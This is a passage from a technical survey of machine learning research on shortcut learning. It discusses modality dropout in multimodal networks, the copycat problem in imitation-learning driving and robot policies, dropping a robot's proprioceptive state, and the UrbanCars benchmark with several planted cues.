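| A, the stronger | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| A or B, equally often | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.15 |

Hiding B during training raises A's weight from 2.4 to 3.0 times B's, and hiding A lowers it to 1.3 times. Which stream is hidden makes little difference to performance while both carry information, but if A stops carrying information, the model trained with B hidden does worst.

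### Speech recognition with missing video

*A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in networks that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements. Audio is the more informative input, but video helps when the sound is poor. Cameras lose frames and speakers turn away, so developers often blank some of the video during training.

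The researchers trained five Mandarin systems with video dropout rates from 0 to 0.7, and tested each with between 0 and 100% of the video missing. Systems trained with more dropout made fewer errors when most or all of the video was missing, but more when little or none was missing.

Three comparisons with an audio-only network suggested why. As the dropout rate rose, the audiovisual network's error rate depended less on how much video was missing and moved towards the audio-only network's constant rate. The two networks' transcripts also became more alike, which the researchers measured by scoring the audiovisual network against the audio-only network's transcripts instead of the correct ones. Their internal features for the same recordings became more similar too, as measured by cosine similarity, which is how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

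Blanking the video makes the network depend too heavily on audio, which Dai and colleagues call *dropout-induced modality bias*. The table shows character error rates from a further experiment (in per cent, lower is better). The networks trained with dropout differ in how many of their training examples had missing frames.

| Training | Complete video | 25% missing | 50% missing | 75% missing | No video |
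|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 25.87 | 26.65 |
| Dropout in every example | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 24.95 | 25.91 |
| Dropout in half the examples | 21.53 | 22.47 | 23.65 | 24.55 | 25.90 |
| Dropout in half, with distillation | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.02 | 25.45 |
| Audio only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |

With complete video, the network without dropout beat the audio-only one by 4.0 points. Dropout in every example cut that lead to 1.9 points, but this may be partly because the network's audio-visual training included no complete videos. When half the examples were complete, the lead shrank by only 0.4 points.

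The bias does more harm when the audio is bad. The researchers took recordings from head-worn microphones and added babble, a kind of noise absent from the networks' training data. Without the babble, the network trained with dropout in every example had an error rate 0.9 points higher than the researchers' final system, which used the distillation described below. With babble louder than the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 decibels), the gap was 8.2 points, 63.8% against 55.7%. Noise makes the audio unreliable without removing it, so this test resembles a failing shortcut more closely than a test with a missing stream does. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because the final system also trained on more complete examples.

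Dropping the dominant stream seems to have the opposite effect. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropping audio slightly improved speech recognition on complete inputs. They also cite sentiment analysis, where dropping text made a model more robust without reducing its normal accuracy. In their own experiments, the bias was milder on two sets of cleaner English recordings, where video dropout acted more like ordinary data augmentation. The effect therefore depends on data quality as well as on which stream is dropped.

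### Preserving what a network learned from complete inputs

Dai and colleagues' remedy uses *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another. They first train a teacher on complete recordings and freeze it. The student has the same design and starts with the teacher's weights, but some of its video frames are blank. For each recording, the student has to transcribe the speech and also produce internal features close to those that the teacher produces from the complete video. The combined loss is

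$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{imitate}} + 0.9\,L_{\text{transcribe}}.$$

The imitation term penalises the student for drifting towards an audio-only solution and encourages it to fill in missing lip movements from neighbouring frames and the sound. Compared with the same training without a teacher, distillation reduced errors by 0.4 to 0.9 points at every level of missing video. The student matched the teacher on complete video.

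With no video, the student's error was still slightly higher than the audio-only network's, at 25.45% against 25.13%. Dai and colleagues therefore added *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that the system switches on only when the video is entirely missing. The adapters lowered the error to 24.94%, just below the audio-only network's. About half of that improvement came from training the adapters on additional altered audio.

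*Conditional dropout* also starts from a network trained on complete inputs. Hao, Zhong and Tang (2024), in *CoLA*, developed it for finding the most prominent object in a scene from a colour image and a depth or thermal image. They freeze the trained encoders, make a copy of each, and train only the copies and the layers that connect them, on a mixture of complete and incomplete pairs. If $F$ is an encoder, $\theta$ its frozen weights, $\theta'$ the copy's weights and $x$ the possibly incomplete input, the features become

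$$g = F(x;\theta) + Z\big(F(x;\theta')\big).$$

$Z$ is a connecting layer whose weights start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first and gains influence only as training moves those weights away from zero. The copies stay active on complete inputs too, so the output on those inputs can change even though the originals are frozen.

On one set of colour and thermal images, the full system scored 0.922 out of 1 with both images, 0.900 with colour alone and 0.864 with thermal alone. Losing an image lowered its score by 0.040 on average, compared with 0.049 to 0.186 for seven earlier systems. The system also includes a component that estimates image quality, so conditional dropout may not account for the whole advantage.

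### Adapting the rate to the stronger stream

If hiding the stronger stream is what helps, the program has to find out which stream that is. The answer can change as training proceeds. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, estimate it for each batch. In a late-fusion network, the score for each class is a sum of contributions from the streams. The program turns each stream's contribution into class probabilities and records $s_i$, the probability it gives to the correct class of example $i$. For streams A and B, it then calculates

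$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i s_i^A}{\sum_i s_i^B}, \qquad q_A = q_{\text{base}}\big(1+\lambda\tanh(\rho-1)\big) \;\text{ if } \rho>1.$$

Here $q_A$ is the probability of hiding A in the next batch. If $\rho$ is 1 or less, the program does not hide A. The same rule applies to B, with the roles of A and B swapped.

In one experiment, $q_{\text{base}}$ and $\lambda$ were both 0.5. If audio gives the correct class an average probability of 60% and video gives it 40%, then $\rho = 1.5$ and the program hides audio 62% of the time. If the averages are 41% and 40%, it still hides audio 51% of the time. The method therefore adapts mainly by choosing which stream to hide, and the size of the lead matters less.

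Wei and colleagues compared it with ModDrop, which hides every stream at a fixed rate. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Dataset | No dropout | ModDrop | Adaptive dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotions; audio and video) | 66.9 | 69.9 | 75.1 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions; audio and video) | 63.0 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| UCF-101 (actions; colour and motion) | 80.5 | 81.4 | 81.9 |

Adaptive dropout did best on all three datasets, but it beat a fixed rate by a large margin only on CREMA-D. On the other two, ModDrop achieved roughly two thirds of adaptive dropout's gain without requiring information about which stream was stronger.

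The researchers also tried changing the gradients instead of hiding an input. On CREMA-D, shrinking the stronger stream's gradient raised accuracy to 74.6%, while enlarging the weaker stream's gradient raised it only to 67.2%. This fits the account of greedy learning, because enlarging the weaker stream's gradient does not slow learning in the stronger stream.

These tests measured accuracy on ordinary data. Wei and colleagues also found that adaptive dropout worked better than ModDrop when streams were missing. Neither result shows that the method can recognise a shortcut. The estimate $s_i$ measures agreement with the training labels, so a deterministic shortcut and an excellent core feature both look like strong streams.

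### Robots that lose sight of the task

In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) use attention to choose which input stream to drop. They trained a two-armed robot to copy human demonstrations. Its control network receives images from three cameras, a written instruction and the robot's motor currents, which indicate how hard the arms are pushing. Attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the action the network calculates. The program averages these weights and adds them up for each stream, giving three shares that sum to 1.

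At each training step, the program hides the stream that had the largest share at the previous step. It does this separately for each example, with a probability that starts at zero, rises to 60% after a fifth of training, and falls back to zero over the last fifth. The loss also contains an entropy term that rewards the network for spreading its attention evenly over the three streams.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training and with random dropping, which chose a stream at random and left out the entropy term. They ran five trials for each task and condition. In the tests with vision loss, the program had a 10% chance of blanking all three cameras each time the network planned a short sequence of movements. The table shows successes out of five.

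| Task | Ordinary, all inputs | Ordinary, vision loss | Targeted, all inputs | Targeted, vision loss | Random, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle upright | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away rubbish | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

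With ordinary training, successes fell from 14 to 2 when the cameras cut out, while the targeted method had 15 in both conditions. The difference under vision loss is large enough to be convincing despite the small number of trials. The individual rows are much less reliable. Without vision, the targeted method had two more successes with the plug and one fewer each with the towel and the rubbish, but losing vision is unlikely to have made the plug easier.

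With the targeted method, the robot also failed every attempt to close the zipper because it couldn't grasp the tab. Less reliance on vision may make precise grasping harder, but Shikada and colleagues note that their observations don't establish this.

The success of the targeted method doesn't show that dropping the dominant stream is better than dropping one at random, because the random-dropping arm also lacked the entropy term. Before dropout began, that term alone had brought the attention shares to 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for motor currents. Dropout then lowered vision's share to 0.19, but it returned to 0.37 when dropout ended. With random dropping, vision's share finished at 0.95. A fair test of targeting would add the entropy term to random dropping, and a run with the entropy term alone would show whether dropout was necessary.

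Attention shares are also an imperfect measure of how much the network depends on each input. Language and vision mix before the program measures attention, so their shares aren't fully separate. The entropy term trains the shares directly, and a network could satisfy it by attending to motor currents without using them much. The trials with vision loss are better evidence, though they tested only brief interruptions. Shikada and colleagues didn't test random dropping under vision loss because random dropping did so poorly with every input available.

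### What a higher rate costs

A network trained on several input streams may do badly when only one is left. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* compared models trained on text and images with models trained on text alone. In 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, the models trained on both did better than the text-only models when given both inputs, but worse when given only text.

Very high dropout rates can correct this if the user knows which stream will remain. In *Negative Co-learning to Positive Co-learning with Aggressive Modality Drop*, Magal, Tran and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise emotions from words, audio and video, then tested it on words alone. Without dropout, it labelled everything "neutral" and was right 27% of the time. Hiding audio and video 80% of the time during training raised accuracy to 47%, slightly above the 45% of a network trained only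 on words. Higher rates lowered accuracy again.

Here the program hid the supporting streams so that the network would depend on words. Doing the same harmed the speech recognisers because they still needed the video. Magal and colleagues chose their settings for text-only use and do not say which drop rate would suit a system that sometimes receives all three streams.

In *AffectVerse*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how different dropout rates affected the performance of a model that recognises emotions from video, audio and text. They applied dropout in a module that learns to predict how the audio and video will continue.

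| Dropout rate | Loss with all inputs, in points | Further loss when an input is missing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.12 |
| 0.15 | 0.57 | about 1.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.95 | 0.66 |

A rate of 0.15 reduced the missing-input gap by 63% and only slightly lowered the score with all inputs. At 0.30, the gap almost disappeared, but the gap is a misleading measure because it also shrinks when the score with all inputs falls. Adding the gap to the drop in the score with all inputs shows how far the score with one input missing is below the score with all inputs at rate 0. This total is about 2.5 points at a rate of 0.15 and 2.6 at 0.30. If both columns average over the same tests, the higher rate therefore made the model worse with all inputs and no better with one missing.

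The best rate also depends on how often inputs go missing in use. By the same figures, a rate of 0.15 beats no dropout when an input is missing in more than about 18% of cases. Below that, the small loss on complete inputs outweighs the benefit.

### Is equal reliance the right goal?

Uneven reliance may be the best response to streams that differ in quality, although several of these methods treat it as a fault to correct. The linear model at the start of this section has its lowest error when A's weight is more than twice B's, because A is more reliable. Hiding A half the time is worthwhile only if A becomes random in more than about 12% of examples.

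Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, question whether balancing methods work. They tested four methods that adjust gradients or losses, including the gradient-shrinking method above, on two datasets of video clips labelled for sentiment. None reliably beat a plain late-fusion network over five runs. With audio and video on the smaller dataset, every method did worse than the plain network, by 1.2 to 7.6 points. With text and video, changes ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.2, and training each encoder separately before joining them gained 1.4 points.

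The two papers disagree less than Wei and colleagues' more favourable results suggest. On the smaller sentiment dataset, Wei and colleagues gained only 0.9 points from shrinking gradients and 1.7 from adaptive dropout. Their largest gains were on CREMA-D, which Kaffeza and colleagues didn't test. Kaffeza and colleagues also didn't test modality dropout, so their critique applies more to the reasoning behind adaptive dropout than to its results.

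That reasoning assumes a stream that fits the training data quickly is too dominant. Kaffeza and colleagues argue that fast learning doesn't show how useful a stream will be on new data, and they tested this with artificial data. In one version, the fast stream was informative in both training and testing. In the other, it predicted every training label but no longer predicted the labels at test time, while a slower stream stayed informative. The balancing method strongly suppressed the fast stream's gradients in both versions.

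| Fast stream | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Deterministic shortcut | 10.1% | 10.1% |

Balancing reduced accuracy slightly when the fast stream was useful and didn't help when it was a shortcut. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy. Presumably, the networks just learned the shortcut later, which then left little gradient for the other stream to learn from, as usual.

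In another artificial task, neither stream alone revealed the label, but the two together did. Balancing cut accuracy from 88% to 76%. The streams looked equally strong throughout, so the method had no imbalance worth correcting, and its adjustments disrupted the joint learning the task required.

No fixed balance, equal or unequal, seems to suit every example. With frozen encoders, the best single set of stream weights gave 79.9% accuracy on the smaller sentiment dataset, while choosing the best weights for each clip gave 88.6%. The 88.6% is an upper limit, because the choice used the correct answers and some clips may have come out right by luck.

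There is even some evidence for protecting the stronger stream. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, classified styles of humour from text, audio and video. Text alone gave 74.9% accuracy. When they joined the streams with layers that let each one attend to the others, overall accuracy was 72.4%, and the text part of the network was only 56.4% accurate when tested separately. Overall accuracy rose to 76.9% when they left the text features unchanged but still let audio and video use them.

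The 56.4% figure may exaggerate the damage, because it measures how well one classifier could use the altered text features, not how much information they still contained. The gain in overall accuracy doesn't depend on that measurement. Kenneth and colleagues also used modality dropout. They trained the network with every stream visible for 15 passes through the data, then showed it all three streams 40% of the time and each smaller combination 10% of the time. It is therefore possible to protect a strong stream while also training the network to work without it.

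Kaffeza and colleagues recommend estimating each stream's usefulness from held-out performance, and Kenneth and colleagues protect the stream with the highest validation accuracy. Testing on held-out data detects a stream that the network has merely memorised. But held-out data from the same source as the training data contain the same shortcuts, so Kenneth and colleagues' method would protect the shortcut.

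## Hiding past motion from models that imitate experts

In imitation learning, a model called a policy learns to choose actions from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, turns every moment of a recording into a training example whose input is what the expert could observe and whose label is what the expert did next. Designers often know in advance that recent motion will give the policy a shortcut, because experts mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago.

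### Why repeating the last action scores well

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how slowly actions change in 100 hours of driving in the CARLA driving simulator. Steering and acceleration each ranged from −1 to 1. Their combined squared change from one frame to the next was below 0.001 in 68.8% of cases and at least 0.1 in only 9.0%.

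Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 50 frames and then driving for 50. A policy that repeats the previous action gets only one frame wrong, the one where the light turns green, without using the light at all. The mistake lasts one frame because the expert's action then appears in the recorded history. When the policy drives the car, the history contains its own actions instead, so it keeps braking because it braked before, and the car never sets off.

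The problem shows up only in *closed-loop* tests, where the policy's actions determine what it observes next. Tests on held-out recordings miss it because the histories in those recordings also come from the expert. Leaving past actions out of the input doesn't solve the problem, because two successive camera images show how the car has just moved.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a rough condition for when training will prefer copying. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of frames where the expert's action changes unpredictably, and suppose copying has a squared error of 1 on those frames and 0 elsewhere. Copying then beats the policy that would actually drive best, $\pi^*$, whenever

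$$\text{MSE}(\pi^*) > \epsilon.$$

If the action changes in 2% of frames, copying has an average error of 0.02. A policy that responds to the scene but is off by 0.2 on every frame has a higher average error, 0.04. The condition isn't rigorous, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, because some third policy might drive well and have a lower error than copying. But it shows why the few frames where the action changes, which are the minority examples here, matter so much.

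### ChauffeurNet and the stop sign

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) introduced past-motion dropout in a driving network from the self-driving car company Waymo. The network's input is a set of top-down drawings of the road, traffic lights, route and other vehicles. One drawing shows the car's own positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots. Waymo trained the network on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving.

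An expert starts braking well before a stop sign, so past motion that shows the car slowing down predicts that it will stop. A network trained to imitate the expert can therefore learn to stop only when the car is already slowing down. When the network drives, the past motion comes from its own earlier decisions. Because it has not started to brake, the past motion shows no slowing, and the network drives past the sign.

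Bansal and colleagues responded by erasing the trail in 50% of training examples, leaving only the car's current position. The network then had to predict the stop from something else in the drawings, such as the sign. The recent positions of other vehicles stayed visible.

The paper doesn't show how much this helped, because all five models in its ablation tests used past-motion dropout. The simplest model, trained with only imitation and this dropout, did well in 20 simulated scenarios with stop signs and 20 with red lights, as one would expect if dropout prevents the stop-sign failure. But it never recovered in the 20 scenarios that started with the car off-centre on the approach to a curve. With a car parked at the side of the road, it crashed about half the time and sometimes got stuck.

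Two other changes dealt with those failures:

- **Synthetic perturbations.** The program moved the car's current position by up to half a metre along each axis, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original route. Every model trained on such examples recovered in at least half of the off-centre scenarios. The examples probably weaken the motion shortcut too, because the trail leads away from the lane centre while the correct path leads back to it.
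- **Added losses.** These penalised collisions, leaving the road and similar errors. The best model also used "imitation dropout", which hides no input despite its name. It switches off the imitation loss on a random half of examples, so that only the added losses count. This model hit the parked car in 10% of scenarios.

The researchers tested the final model on 20 scenarios, with and without the stop sign in the drawings. It behaved correctly in all of them, so it was responding to the sign and not just to its own braking. This is good evidence about the final model as a whole, but it doesn't show what any single part of the method contributed. The simplest model predicted recorded driving more accurately than the final model but drove much worse.

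### The copycat problem and an adversary

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this failure the copycat problem and proposed that it occurs only when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations.

They tested the idea on six simulated robots. Each policy saw the robot's joint positions at the current and previous moments, but no velocities. They then trained a small network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. On all six tasks, the imitators were more predictable than the experts they imitated. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the error in predicting the imitator's actions was about an eighth of the error in predicting the expert's. One walking robot kept its right knee extended until it fell over, and some of the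 running robots never started to move.

Their remedy trains a second network, the adversary $D$, to detect copying. An encoder $E$ turns the observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ predicts the expert's action $a_t$ from them. The adversary is trained to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the same features, and the encoder's loss rises when that prediction is accurate.

Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, because it would also remove most of what predicts the current one. So the adversary receives the current action as well:

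$$\min_{E,F}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t),\,a_t\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(e_t,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a prediction error and $\alpha$ sets the adversary's influence. $D$ already has any information the two actions share, so removing it from the features would not increase $D$'s error. Training therefore pushes the encoder to remove only what the features reveal about the previous action beyond that shared information. The full method also adds noise to the features and penalises the amount of information they carry.

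The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

| Robot | Single frame | Plain history | History dropout | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 |

The adversarial method beat plain history on all six tasks. History dropout did worse than plain history on five of them, and on Ant it scored well below even the single-frame policy.

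### Keyframe weighting and residual actions

The 2021 paper by Wen and colleagues leaves the input alone and changes the weight of each frame. A small network first learns to predict the expert's action from past actions only. Its squared error is large where the expert reacts to something new, such as a light turning green:

$$\text{APE}_t = \big(\psi(a_{t-1},a_{t-2},\dots)-a_t\big)^2.$$

The real policy then trains with more weight on frames where this error is high, which makes copying more expensive.

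The comparison included history dropout and DAGGER, which lets the learner act, collects an expert's answers about what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and adds them to the training data. DAGGER addresses the cause directly because the histories then contain the learner's own motion. It used 120,000 expert answers in CARLA and 1,000 for each robot. The CARLA columns show the percentage of test trips completed in dense traffic, and the robot columns show rewards. All policies used images as input.

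| Policy | CARLA, speed given | CARLA, speed withheld | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 42.7 | 9.2 | 601 | 4 | 481 |
| Plain history | 33.0 | 25.7 | 740 | 615 | 614 |
| History dropout | 34.0 | 25.3 | 617 | 96 | 594 |
| Adversarial method | 35.7 | 27.4 | 735 | 270 | 534 |
| DAGGER | 35.2 | 28.3 | 1,034 | 822 | 699 |
| Keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 | 951 | 819 | 769 |

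History dropout made almost no difference in CARLA and did worse than plain history on all three robots. The adversarial method worked well with joint positions but lost its advantage with images. Keyframe weighting did best among the methods that needed no further help from the expert, but it only matched the single-frame policy when the policy could read its speed directly. It also needs tuning, because the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane when the keyframes had too much weight. Wen and colleagues warn that noisy action labels would get high weights too.

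Chuang and colleagues instead designed a network in which copying the previous action is hard to learn. One branch takes the history as input and learns to predict only the change in action, $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$, which is always zero for a policy that copies. A second branch takes the current image and the first branch's features, and outputs the action. The second branch's loss can't alter the first branch, so training can't put the previous action back into those features. When the loss was allowed to alter the first branch, completed trips in dense traffic fell from 52.0 to 45.0 out of 100.

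In the same test, the single-frame policy completed 13.1 trips, plain history 34.1, history dropout 35.6, keyframe weighting 41.9 and DAGGER 42.7. Chuang and colleagues conclude that history dropout can't solve the problem here. That seems right for familiar conditions, but in dense traffic and unfamiliar weather, history dropout raised completed trips from 6.0 to 16.7, close to the new method's 19.0. With only three training runs per method, it's hard to know how reliable this result is.

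They also tested directly for copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, and replaced every past image with the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The plain-history policy stopped in 40.9% of these cases, although the current image was unchanged. The figure was 23.0% with keyframe weighting and 16.2% with the new method. They didn't report a figure for history dropout.

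All three comparisons may underestimate ChauffeurNet's method. Each added a dropout layer to the past observations, and such layers normally blank individual numbers, not the whole history. If half the pixels of an earlier image are missing, the rest still show how the car moved. Even if the layer in the 2022 study blanked whole images, a 50% rate would have hidden all six past images in only 1 example in 64, whereas ChauffeurNet hid the entire trail in half of its examples. A fair test would hide the whole history at once, and none of these papers clearly did that.

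### What a hidden history takes away

A policy without any history loses information, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car or anything around it is moving, or a pedestrian who has just gone out of view behind a van. In the CARLA results, the single-frame policy completed more trips than the one with plain history when it was given the car's speed, but without the speed its success rate fell from 42.7% to 9.2%. Speed was also uncertain in a ChauffeurNet training example with the trail erased, so the model's prediction of the next position was spread out along the direction of travel.

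Robots that handle objects also benefit from some history. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, studied a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Proprioceptive state is the robot's reading of its own position, such as where its gripper is. On 20 multi-stage simulated kitchen tasks, the model succeeded 28.2% of the time with the current state and 39.0% with the last eight states. Eight copies of the current state gave 30.8%, so most of the gain came from information about past motion rather than from the extra inputs.

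On simpler tasks, however, the benefit of adding history disappeared as the history grew towards 96 frames, and performance eventually got worse, especially for knobs and switches. History helped when it was fed to the part of the network that generates movements, but feeding the same eight states to the vision-language part slightly lowered success, from 34.4% to 33.8%. Most of these results come from a single training run.

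Dropout hides the history only some of the time so that the policy can still benefit from it. But as with modality dropout, the policy can learn to use the scene when the history is hidden and still copy when it is visible, as it always is when the policy drives. Copying remains the best rule for recorded data unless training with dropout enables the policy to predict the expert's actions more accurately from the scene than by copying.

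Another option is to hide the history when it is likely to mislead. *Not All History Helps* (2026) argues that a driving system's earlier plans are useful in steady motion but can mislead when the car brakes, stops or sets off again. Its planner, StableDrive, suppresses history it estimates to be unreliable, during driving as well as training.

### Dropping a robot's own state

A robot's current position can be a shortcut even when the policy receives no history. If every demonstration follows nearly the same path, the gripper's position shows how far along that path the robot is, and the policy can replay the rest without locating the object.

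Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that this happens mainly when the motion changes, as when an arm has to locate its target. They let a vision-only policy control a simulated robot, but handed ten time steps to a policy that also saw the robot's state. The switch hardly affected success during steady movement but clearly reduced it when the motion was changing. Their explanation is that a few numbers describing the gripper lower the loss faster than small differences between images do, so the visual part of the network learns less.

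They also ran one of the few direct tests of state dropout. The table shows their average results over eight simulated tasks, with five training runs each, and their total successes on six real-robot tasks, with 20 trials each.

| Policy | Simulated tasks, success in per cent | Real robots, successes out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 72.6 | 76 |
| Vision and state | 62.8 | 52 |
| Vision and state, with state dropout | 73.3 | 70 |
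| Vision and state, with gradient adjustment | 80.7 | 99 |

State dropout removed most or all of the harm from adding the state, but the policy was only about as good as one that never had the state. The gradient adjustment did better. It slows learning from the state only around changes of motion, so the policy can still use the state for the rest of the movement. Dropout was better on one task, pushing an object around a wall, with 79.2% against 73.6%.

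Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect, in *SLA*, a vision-language-action model. They trained it on uncluttered scenes and tested it on 50 simulated tasks, in both similar and randomly altered scenes.

| State hidden in training | Similar scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5 | 20.7 |
| 25% | 86.0 | 72.3 |
| 50% | 66.5 | 41.3 |
| 75% | 72.1 | 51.6 |
| 100% | 62.4 | 50.9 |

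Hiding the state 25% of the time raised success in altered scenes from 20.7% to 72.3%. But these runs varied the dropout rate only in the last stage of training. They all started from the same model, whose earlier training included state dropout, and this may have put the 0% run at a disadvantage. The results also fall sharply at 50% and rise again at 75%, which is hard to explain by the dropout rate alone, so results may vary a lot between runs. The experiment is better evidence that some state dropout helps than that 25% is the right amount.

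Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, removed the proprioceptive state altogether. They trained a real robot to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. Each entry is the number of successes in 30 trials.

| State input | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected by hand for the table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
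| Random error of up to 5 cm in height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| None | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| None, with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row shows that the state caused the failure, since correcting that one number was enough to fix it. Adding random errors to the state, which is milder than dropout, also helped a good deal. Removing the state worked only when the cameras showed everything relevant to the task and the policy's outputs were movements relative to the gripper's current position. A policy without state that output absolute positions or joint angles failed every trial in a new position. Zhao and colleagues also note that a policy without state may need more training when the background changes.

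*Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports the opposite result. Removing the state cut average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, from 94.5% to 24.5%, even though the policy predicted recorded movements as accurately as before. The policy without state mostly failed at grasping. When the researchers restarted its failed attempts from just before the grasp, the policy with state succeeded in 94.4% of them. But the team that ran the pen experiment also used LIBERO, and their policy scored 94.5% without state and 93.8% with it. The two papers used different models, and neither result explains the other. Hiding the state is also a bad idea if the cameras may cut out, as they did in the trials by Shikada and colleagues.

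### Driving planners that learn by driving

Recent work on driving suggests that the problem comes less from the input than from learning from recordings. *DriveMLP* (2026) compared planners with and without the car's own state in closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving in which higher scores are better.

| Planner and training | Without own state | With own state |
|---|---|---|
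| Small network, imitation | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Transformer, imitation | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Small network, reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 90.4 |

The same input lowered the scores of both imitation planners but raised the score of the one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a planner for the results of its own driving. A planner that only repeats its last action does badly in this training, so planners have to learn when their own motion is informative. Dropout may then remove useful information. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *CarPlanner* that hiding the car's history helped a planner trained by imitation but hurt one trained by reinforcement learning.

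For planners that still learn from recordings, *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) argues for changing the architecture instead of using dropout, because dropout can make it harder to train one network on several tasks at once. Its planner processes the scene separately from the car's own motion, then combines the two.

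## Comparison with other remedies, and tests with several shortcuts

Hiding past motion from a model addresses a shortcut that designers can identify in advance. Real data usually contain several shortcuts, and removing one may make a model rely more on the others. Most tests so far can't detect this because they contain only one known shortcut.

### Two planted cues in UrbanCars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the *UrbanCars* dataset to test for it. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The model must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the car type 95% of the time (an alley for urban cars, for example, or a forest road for country cars), and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The mismatches are independent, so both cues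 are wrong in only 0.25% of images.

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the images where both cues are misleading, so Li and colleagues also measured how far accuracy fell when only one was. The table gives accuracy on the training mix of images, in per cent, and the drops from that level, in percentage points.

| Training | Training mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
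| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Mixup | 98.3 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for one pass | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | 94.6 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
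| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When Group DRO had labels for only one cue, the drop for the other cue at least doubled. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, reduced the drop for the object but tripled it for the background.

JTT's result depended on when its first network stopped training. After one pass through the data, that network's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were around 71%. Stopping early therefore mainly finds images with the wrong background, while stopping later is better for finding images with the wrong object, so no single stopping point finds both kinds well.

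Mixup slightly reduced all three drops, even though it failed on the planted cues that Chidambaram and Ge used. Those cues had no exceptions, while each cue here is wrong 5% of the time. Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores, did better than either version of JTT when both cues misled, and it did not increase either single-cue drop.

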